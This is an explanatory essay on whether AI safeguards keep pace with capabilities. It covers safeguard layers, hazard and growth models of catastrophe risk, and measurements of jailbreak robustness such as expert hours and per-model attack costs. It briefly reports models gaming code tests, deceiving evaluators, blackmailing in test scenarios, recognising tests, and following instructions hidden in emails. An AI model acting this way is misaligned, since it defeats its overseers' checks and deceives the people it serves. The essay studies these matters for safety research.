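# Can AI safeguards keep pace with AI capabilities?

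## What is racing against what

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They power chatbots, coding tools and agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The abilities that make them useful can also be used for harm. A model that writes good software can write malware, and one that summarises research papers might help somebody plan an attack with a pathogen. Developers therefore build safeguards, technical measures in or around a model to stop harmful use. Safeguards are one part of protection against these harms, along with oversight of the models themselves and society's own defences, from software updates to vaccine stockpiles.

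AI capabilities and safeguards are both improving. People in AI policy disagree about whether safeguards can keep up, and those who disagree often mean different things by "keeping up".

### The argument and the reply to it

The optimistic argument is that the most capable models can do more damage each year, but the measures against that damage also improve, so the danger need not grow. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* (2025), a trade press article, opened with nearly this argument. It covered the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose testers had found that breaking the best-protected models now required longer and more elaborate attacks.

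The argument has a causal basis, since better models can also improve safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes AI agents that find unknown flaws in software, which lets defenders patch them early. Attackers can use the same agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI will speed up safety and capability equally: safety is harder to measure, so it may be harder to accelerate.

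The main reply accepts that both sides are improving. It denies that anything follows from this until someone compares how fast each side improves and where each one started. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the reply in symbols. They write $C_{AI}(t)$ for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$, and $C_{control}(t)$ for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The capability-control gap is

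$$G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t)$$

and it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. That much is algebra. The more useful part of their discussion is that the direction of the gap doesn't settle whether anyone is safe. A widening gap may still leave an adequate margin. A gap that stays the same may describe an arrangement that was unsafe to begin with.

Suppose a developer's safeguards let through two of every hundred harmful requests one year, and one of every hundred the next. If each leaked answer can do twice as much damage in the second year, the expected harm per hundred attempts stays the same. If it can do four times as much, the expected harm doubles, even though the safeguards have become twice as effective. And if the first year's harm was already intolerable, keeping it at that level is not enough.

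Nobody can calculate this gap for real models, because neither quantity in the formula has an agreed unit and subtraction requires a common one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore call the gap conceptual shorthand. The formula still helps explain statements that appear to conflict. In March 2025 AISI wrote that the gap between capabilities and mitigations "is growing fast", and nine months later it reported that safeguards were improving. Both can be right, because safeguards can improve while falling further behind capabilities.

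"Need not grow" is therefore a fair but weak conclusion. It means that protection could keep up, but concluding that it will requires the rates.

### How developers safeguard a model

A user who wants help with a weapon from a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers, faces several obstacles.

Some safeguards are built into the model. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, using human raters' scores to push it towards the kind of answer that scores well. Developers also construct jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into answering what it should refuse) and train the model to resist them, but they need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues describe a game of cat and mouse in which developers keep patching the model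 as attackers find new tricks.

Classifiers are separate models that screen both the user's request and the main model's answer, and block whatever they flag as harmful. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against misuse, though the filters need extra computing power and some attacks still get past them.

A user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several conversations. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time may not flag any of them. To catch this, developers monitor what an account does over time and can close it. Some misuse is still hard to spot, and strict enforcement can shut out researchers who probe models to make them safer.

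The bluntest measure is for the developer to restrict who may use the model at all. Naver, a South Korean internet company, says in its safety framework that when it identifies a risk, it will either open the system only to authorised users or withhold it until it has added further safeguards. Other developers can release a model in stages, to larger and larger groups.

Engineers call this layering "defence-in-depth". Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together let through only one in a thousand if their misses were independent. The misses are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who can try again will look for a wording that beats every layer at once. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a category.

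Most of these layers also depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without a classifier or an account. Further training can undo the model's refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies or force an update on them. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering the training data can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also deprive the model of some useful knowledge.

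### Misuse and misbehaviour

The layers above are mostly designed to prevent harm by users. Safeguards also have to cover models that act against their developers' intentions.

This has already happened on a small scale. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 habitually gamed the test cases meant to check its code, and that OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. Leike leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In this field, "alignment" means getting a model to use its abilities as people intend, and "control" means limiting the damage that a badly aligned model could do.

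The two dangers call for different work, and AISI has one team on safeguards against misuse and others on control and alignment. To guard against a model's own misbehaviour, developers can read the reasoning it writes before answering, confine it to a closed computing environment, or require a person to approve its actions. Each has a known flaw. A model that developers have trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. Confinement keeps a model from doing some of the jobs people want done. Human reviewers are slow and tend to trust machines too much.

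Testing is also harder for misbehaviour than for jailbreaks. Testers can imitate a jailbreaker, who attacks from outside, but a model being tested for misbehaviour may recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, so a good result may mean less than it appears to. In February 2026 they still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control altogether. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, described capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

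Progress on one danger can leave the other unchanged. A perfectly obedient model would help a user who wanted to poison someone. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. Leike adds that the simple training methods that have made Claude better behaved would also make it "pretty easy" to produce an evil version that was just as capable.

Some cases fall between the two. An outsider can hide instructions in an email, and an AI agent that reads the email may follow them against the wishes of both its user and its developer. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that nobody knows how to secure agents completely against such attacks. He says the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit what it can damage.

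### What would count as winning

Whether protection can win depends on what winning means, and at least three meanings are in circulation.

The strictest standard is that no serious failure ever happens. Safety engineers sometimes set absolute goals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Even that goal allows parts to fail, as long as no single failure kills anyone. For frontier AI, the strictest standard looks unachievable on present evidence. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and Bengio and colleagues expect that risk management will fail to prevent some incidents.

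A more ordinary standard is that risk stays below an agreed level. This is what risk management means in most industries, and Ziosi and colleagues define it as eliminating risk or reducing it until it is acceptable. But nobody has agreed on the level for AI, and developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits that aviation and nuclear power use.

Estimates of the present risk don't help much either, because even someone who believes in steady progress can't tell from them when the risk will fall below a tolerable level. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, a large improvement that still leaves at least a one in twenty chance. The same article quotes the computer scientist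 Stuart Russell as saying that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the levels of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors.

The most modest standard is that safeguards delay harm long enough for society to adapt. Rescorla leans towards this view. He thinks it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can turn to open models, and wants policy to focus on the consequences of misuse. Casper and Mindermann have moved closer to this position. They now treat societal resilience as a separate pillar of safety research, because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is insufficient. Resilience measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, keeping offline backups and stockpiling medicines. There is little evidence on how well these measures work against AI-enabled harm, so even this standard may not be easy to meet.

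A hypothetical case shows how much these standards differ. A developer builds a model that can break into the old software that many hospitals use. Its safeguards hold for a year, and in that time the software's makers use the model to find and patch most of the flaws. Then an equally capable open-weight model appears, and a criminal gang removes its refusals and uses it to attack hospitals. Nearly all the attacks fail, but one hospital that hadn't installed the patches loses its systems for a week, and patients die.

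Protection succeeded if the aim was to buy time, since a year's delay turned a national emergency into a local one, but not if the aim was to prevent any serious failure. We can't judge whether risk stayed below an agreed level because in this story, as in reality, nobody had agreed on one beforehand.

### Who leans which way

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient". They report broad agreement on this, but their contributors disagree about how adequate existing safeguards will be.

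In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) compares the rates of change using graphs based on his intuitions, not data. He thinks that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The worst news, in his view, is that society is not getting ready.

Leike is more hopeful than he has ever been and thinks alignment looks increasingly solvable. He reports that simple training interventions reduced one family of misbehaviour, including blackmail in test scenarios, to essentially zero in Claude models from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He also says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce.

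Evan Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried. He is most concerned about training that rewards a model for pursuing goals in the world over long periods, such as running a business, which could favour models that seek power and hide their aims. He had earlier put the chance that this would prove catastrophic at 20–25%. When he wrote in late 2025, developers had done little training of that kind.

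## When improvement on both sides is enough

Opinions like these are hard to compare without a rule for when safety is improving fast enough. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, offers a simple one in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He treats AI capability as a single scale and marks two points on it for each developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

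As with the capability-control gap, the starting margin matters as well as the rates of improvement. Carlsmith names three factors that decide the outcome. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation, which includes capability tests and forecasts, shows people where the frontier and the edge of the range are. Capability restraint holds the frontier back while safety catches up. The essay compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation), and they need the patience to stand still until it has melted (restraint). Improving the lamp isn't enough if the explorers can't find the slime, so safety progress also needs risk evaluation.

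Carlsmith calls this a toy model and lists some of what it omits. Capability has many dimensions, and a developer that could build a system safely may still build it carelessly. Each developer also has its own frontier and safety range, so one cautious company doesn't make everyone safe. In the model, a system is either inside the safety range or outside it, whereas real risk comes in degrees.

### The hazard law

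Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, replaces the hard edge with a probability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows an AI lab from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, $\lambda$, is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

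$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

$F$ is the capability of the lab's best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge.

State hazard, $h(F)$, is the danger per month of having a model of capability $F$ in operation. The longer a model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard, $k(F)$, is the danger per unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Multiplying it by the speed of progress, $dF/dt$, gives the danger per month. A lab that stops improving its models eliminates step hazard at once, but still faces the state hazard of the model it is running.

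Gan's model multiplies both kinds of hazard by $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is safety knowledge. Each increase of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) in $S$ halves the hazard. Measuring safety knowledge by how much hazard it removes provides, at least in theory, the common unit that Sienicki and Sienicki's gap lacked.

The condition for winning follows in two steps. Write $B$ for everything inside the brackets, which is the hazard the lab would face with no safety knowledge at all. Taking logarithms gives $\ln\lambda = \ln B - S$. Differentiating with respect to time gives

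$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{d\ln B}{dt} - \frac{dS}{dt}$$

so the hazard falls exactly when

$$\frac{dS}{dt} > \frac{d\ln B}{dt}$$

For the danger to fall, safety knowledge must grow faster than the logarithm of the unprotected hazard. If the unprotected hazard doubles every six months, safety research has to halve the hazard in less than six months each time. If each halving takes exactly six months, the danger stays constant, and if it takes eight, the danger keeps growing even though safety improves every month.

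The lab in Gan's scenario loses in this way when it develops at full speed. It spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. Each month of that research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent, enough to halve it in about eight months. After 18 months, the hazard is about a fifth of what it would be without the research. But without the research it would have grown about 1,200-fold, so the actual hazard has still risen from 0.0047 a month to 1.20. If it stayed at that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent.

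### An example: 57 times the permitted risk

A hazard that is falling can still be too high, so Gan also asks how long it takes to bring the hazard under a fixed limit. The idea of a limit comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed capping the risk each frontier company may create per month, for example at 1 percent. Gan combines a limit of this kind with a deadline, which requires the lab to reach each capability level at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The deadline stands in for a rival. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models the rival's behaviour directly.

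In the scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The final model's state hazard, before any safety knowledge, is 2.82 a month. The lab therefore has to reduce it by a factor of

$$\frac{2.82}{0.0492} \approx 57$$

Each halving divides the hazard by two, so the number of halvings needed is $\ln 57/\ln 2$, or about 5.8.

How long a halving takes depends on how much computing power the lab devotes to safety. If the lab devotes all of its computing power to safety, it has 20 times the usual amount for that work, but because of diminishing returns it learns only about 2.7 times as fast. A halving then takes 2.9 months instead of eight, and the lab needs at least 17.2 months to comply. It has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the permitted delay adds 12.

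Now suppose safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes. A halving takes nearly six months, the minimum rises to about 34 months, and the lab runs out of time. It doesn't help to pause, slow down or do the research in a different order, since the lab must produce the knowledge somehow and cannot produce it any faster. The regulator would have to allow a longer delay or a looser ceiling. By the same arithmetic, the ceiling would have to rise from 0.049 to at least 0.082 a month. The break-even point is 57 percent of the assumed productivity. (That this matches the 57-fold gap is a coincidence.)

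Even these figures are generous, because a lab that spends all its computing power on safety never builds the final model. Gan tests a plan that a lab could carry out. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so following the original development path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research. This plan meets both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, the paper leaves open whether any plan works.

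The plan also relies on early safety knowledge still protecting later, stronger models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises from the bottom of the scale to the top, the plan fails even at the assumed productivity.

### Where the numbers come from

The inputs, including the year of permitted delay, are judgements rather than measurements, and Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, full-speed development is assumed to last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan says that the results show what these judgements imply and are not estimates.

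The time per halving is the least certain number, because nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's estimate that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the period, then calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have the same effect. Equating the regime with a different pause could give a different productivity, and the margin in the example isn't wide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but that comparison doesn't establish how much hazard a month of research removes.

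The 75 percent is also well above many other estimates, including the medians of 5 to 10 percent in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. Gan reports that lower figures leave the required productivity unchanged, but that is true only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. Suppose the ceiling stays at 0.0492 a month and the full-speed risk is 5 percent, with everything else as before. The final model's unprotected hazard is then only about twice the ceiling, and the lab needs about one halving instead of six. People who agree on the law can therefore still disagree widely about how much safety has to catch up.

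### Small monthly risks add up

Hazard accumulates. If $H$ is the total hazard over a period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

Over one year, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives $H = 0.12$ and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. Over ten years, the probability is about 70 percent. If the hazard never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain.

The claim that the danger "need not grow" is not enough for lasting safety, because a constant danger above zero is still fatal in the long run. The danger has to shrink fast enough that its total over time stays finite.

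It matters for regulation too. A lab that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. This is slightly worse than the 75 percent it faced with no ceiling, because at full speed it would finish in 18 months and be exposed to the hazard for less time. Gan's simulated labs do far better. The plan that begins with a year of safety research leaves an 8 percent risk at the lowest productivity for which it works, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. But the ceiling alone doesn't guarantee such a low risk. Capping cumulative hazard at 0.1 over the whole period would keep the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent, however the lab spread the risk across months.

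### How slowing down can add risk

It may seem obvious that slower development is safer, but with a cumulative measure it depends on what people do with the extra time. Leave out safety knowledge for a moment and add up the hazard by capability level instead of by month:

$$H = \int_0^1 h(F)\,\frac{dt}{dF}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

The quantity $dt/dF$ is the time the lab spends at each level. A slower lab spends longer at every level, so it accumulates more state hazard. Its total step hazard stays the same because it climbs the same steps. So if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only adds danger. Under that assumption, a rule in Gan's scenario that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes the lab do its research with models from 21 months earlier raises it by 16.8 points, because most of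 the delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

When safety research does work, a month's pause saves roughly

$$mA - w$$

of cumulative hazard. Here $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in the month, $A$ is all the hazard still to come, which that knowledge will reduce, and $w$ is the hazard of keeping the current model running while the lab waits. At the start of the period, $m$ is 0.086, $A$ is 1.386 and $w$ is only 0.002, so the month saves about 0.117. The saving shrinks as development proceeds and turns negative shortly before month 16. By then the current model is itself very dangerous and there is little development left for new knowledge to protect.

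These figures assume that the lab resumes at the pace it would have had anyway, but it may resume faster because computing power grows during the pause. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start, during which safety research achieves nothing, still lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points, because the lab then moves faster through the most dangerous levels. This result holds only if step hazard rises in proportion to speed. If rushing is disproportionately dangerous, the catch-up could do more harm than the pause prevented. This is the worry about an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power that a lab can suddenly put to work when a pause ends.

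Slowing AI development may also add less safety research than it appears to. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing, but sets out the argument that alignment researchers need powerful models to study, and increasingly to help with the work, so slowing AI also slows their research. If this is right, a pause should come later, when the available models are better.

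Gan's numbers give this argument limited support. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to start a 12-month pause is still the beginning. The best time moves to about month nine only if half of the early knowledge also becomes outdated. In that case, an immediate pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 30 percent, and waiting until month nine reduces it by only three more points, to 27 percent.

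Slowing down has other downsides that the hazard law doesn't include. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power over AI or let authoritarian governments gain ground. He still thinks society should "build the brakes", because safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most of the work.

### When faster growth is safer

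*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a well-known paper in the economics of growth, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that speeding up technology usually lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe. The paper covers technology as a whole over the very long run rather than 18 months at an AI lab, but it also judges safety by cumulative risk, the area under the hazard curve.

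Their simplest model has only state hazard. Suppose civilisation has to pass through a dangerous range of technology before it reaches a safe one. Moving faster shortens the time spent in the dangerous range, so cumulative risk falls, even if the hazard in the next few years goes up. If no safe range exists, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

That leaves open why advanced technology should ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that richer societies will pay for safety. In their second model, technology $A$ sets how much people could consume, and a planner chooses the share $x$ that they do consume, giving up the rest to reduce risk. The hazard is

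$$\delta = \bar{\delta}A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\quad \beta > 1$$

so technology always raises the hazard directly and sacrifice lowers it. Taking logarithms again gives the condition. If technology grows at rate $g$, the hazard falls when the consumed share $x$ shrinks faster than $(\alpha/\beta)g$. For instance, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and growth of 2 percent a year, the consumed share has to shrink by more than 1 percent a year. People can still get richer while this happens, because total consumption, $Ax$, can grow at just under 1 percent. If the share keeps shrinking at such a steady rate, the hazard shrinks exponentially and cumulative risk is finite.

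Whether the planner will give up consumption for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly enough, a rich society makes this trade readily. In that case, the hazard rises while people are poor and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes society wealthy and cautious sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that their result breaks down if safety doesn't speed up along with technology. In their counterexample, the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves on a fixed timetable, $(1+t)^{-2}$. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{1/2}$, the hazard is $(1+t)^{-3/2}$, which adds up to 2 over all time and leaves a survival chance of about 14 percent. If technology instead grows as $(1+t)^{3/2}$, the hazard is $(1+t)^{-1/2}$. This still falls toward zero, but it adds up to infinity,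 so the chance of survival is zero. An observer who knew only that the yearly risk was falling could not tell the two cases apart.

The optimistic result requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. The worry about AI looks more like an unbalanced acceleration, in which frontier models progress faster while laws, testing methods and institutions keep to their old pace. The result also requires somebody who can choose safety for everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the spending that brings risk down. An earlier version of the model behind the optimistic result, by Aschenbrenner alone, found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

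Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) are more careful about speed in the newest version of their paper. They write in the abstract that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Faster growth brings more consumption and less risk up to that rate, but beyond it, more consumption comes with more risk.

The disagreement with Gan is therefore smaller than it looks, because the models make different assumptions about how safety improves. In Gan's model, a lab needs time to build up safety knowledge, so delay can reduce risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, safety improves as technology and wealth grow, so delay mostly prolongs exposure to risk. Whether delay would make frontier AI safer depends in large part on which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither paper has the data to settle that.

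### What waiting costs people alive today

The only harm from waiting considered so far is the danger of existing technology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adds deaths from ordinary causes. About 170,000 people die every day, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on AI risk for decades, thinks superintelligent AI could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

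Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it if they survive the launch. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom cites a minimal model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in safety has fallen to the yearly death rate from other causes. If that death rate is 2.5 percent, a year's wait that raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 84 percent is worthwhile, because the gain is 5 percent of the original chance. A wait that raises it only to 81 percent isn't, because the gain is 1.25 percent.

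The best delay before launch is longest when safety research is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people die. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is a single-digit number of years or less, though it can be longer when the initial risk is very high. If the risk is extreme and safety barely improves, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

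In a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The calculations also count only the interests of existing people. Counting future generations can change the answer a great deal. Bostrom points out that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

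## How the strength of safeguards is measured

Nobody can yet measure how much hazard safety work removes, so testers instead measure how hard it is to get past a particular model's safeguards. They count the hours an expert needs, the money spent searching for a way through, or the share of attacks that work, and a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, describes the resulting lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models, even as developers rely on them more and more.

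### Hours of expert work

The most widely quoted figure comes from AISI, whose testers pose as malicious users and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. An expert took 10 minutes to find one that worked for biological misuse on one leading model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the effort needed for a similar result rose roughly 40-fold.

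The type of work also changed. The tester only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to get past the first model's safeguards, but had to invent a new attack for the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to do the same. Testers had still got past the safeguards of every system AISI had tested, including the second model, so by this measure safeguards delay experts but don't stop them.

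Two models are weak evidence of a trend. AISI doesn't name them, and some of the difference may come from who built them rather than when. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of AISI's red team (the people who play the attacker), says that among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, a tenfold difference between models from the same period.

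Xander Davies himself calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that the attackers change between tests. A team that has learned from the last model brings better tools to the next one, so seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved. If the next model shares the weakness that took seven hours to find, the team could break it in minutes, and its measured strength would drop even though nobody had weakened the safeguards.

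Davies sees the attackers' learning as a reason for pessimism as well as a measurement problem. He says that over two years of testing, whenever defenders improved, his team responded with more sophisticated attacks. He thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries, and he expects attacks to grow more complex. AISI's attacks have succeeded every time, which supports his view. But each success has taken more effort, at least in biology, and few criminals have the skill or patience of a government red team. Davies said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would hold for seven hours.

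### Developer, category and access

A model's score depends heavily on what the tester asks it for. Davies describes one model that resisted requests for biological misuse for about five hours and other harmful requests for about 10 minutes. This 30-fold gap within one model is nearly as large as the 40-fold increase between two models. According to AISI, the gap exists because developers build some monitors to catch only one category of request, and because they can block a category with few innocent uses without disrupting much legitimate work. Even within a category, AISI found models that answered some forbidden requests without a jailbreak.

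The strength of safeguards also depends on how people access the model. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Hosted models can also become harder to protect when a developer lets customers retrain them or use them without some of their safeguards.

Capability makes less difference to a model's resistance to attack than some people expected when Davies started in the field. They thought models would eventually be clever enough to see through an attack. AISI checked this with data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. More capable models did a little better on the whole, but GPQA scores accounted for just under 10 percent of the variation in resistance ($R^2 =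 0.097$). AISI warns that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if the monitors around it haven't kept up.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into them. This is plausible, but the $R^2$ doesn't show it. The 90 percent of the variation in robustness that GPQA scores don't explain could come from investment, differences in design or noise, and AISI publishes no comparison of robustness with spending. GPQA is also an imperfect measure of capability, as Davies admits.

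### What a search costs

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that measures robustness in dollars, provides better support for AISI's conclusion. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from public sources, and built tools to combine them. They drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 by hand.

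In June and July 2026 they tried these 1,500 attacks on the flagship models of four developers. The full test set had 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tested every attack on a small sample of requests, and used more requests only for the attacks that did well. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one domain.

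| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The first two dollar figures are estimates of the average cost of finding a working attack. If 63 attacks in 1,000 work on Grok 4.5, someone who tries attacks at random needs about 16 attempts to find one that works. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they need about 56. The total then depends on the cost of each attempt, with a correction for attacks that largely duplicate one another.

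That method can't be used when every attempt fails, because there is no success rate to start from. But zero successes in 1,000 attempts don't prove that the true rate is zero. If three in every thousand possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. A tester can therefore say only that the rate is probably no higher than three in a thousand. The highest plausible success rate gives the lowest plausible cost of finding a combination that works. For the two strongest models, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group's press release, puts this at over $14,200. The real cost could be ten times as much, and if no combination works, the search would never succeed.

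The figure is also a lower bound only for attackers who don't adjust their attacks according to how the model responds. Timm and colleagues left out methods that do this, although they say that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Someone who used them might spend less than $14,200. This may partly explain why AISI, whose experts invent new attacks when old ones fail, had broken every system it tested by late 2025, while FAR.AI's fixed list of attacks failed against two models in 2026.

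*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group's own summary, explains that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it on a market. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, others can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. Software graded the answers, and people who checked 600 of them found that it had missed 23.6 percent of the real successes and counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and wouldn't count as universal.

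More basically, no one checked whether the answers were true. The human graders weren't specialists in weapons or biology. They judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess, and a confident but wrong answer can meet that standard. AISI similarly warns that the model compliance measured in its 40-fold comparison doesn't show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it. Compliance scores therefore overstate the danger of a model that often gets the science wrong, and they don't reflect the added danger when a later model complies just as often but gets the science right.

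Even with these reservations, the gap in the table is too wide to be an artefact of grading. All four models were their developers' flagships. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class, with a defence that another developer already uses. That fits AISI's view that effort matters more than capability, although FAR.AI didn't measure spending either. The change between two versions of Grok also fits that view. Ten of the expert-designed attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one in each of the other four domains. xAI seems to have fixed the weaknesses in biology but not those in the other domains.

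A gap like this weakens the protection that the better-protected models offer. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can try Grok 4.5, so any dangerous ability that both models have is only as hard to access as it is on the less protected one.

### Success per attempt

Many benchmarks report the share of attacks that succeed. This takes little effort to measure, so testers can cover dozens of models, but the result depends on what they count as an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, measures ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks separately. Testers first send a model plain harmful requests, then the same requests altered with known jailbreak techniques. Two models that refuse the plain requests equally often can differ greatly in how often they refuse the altered ones.

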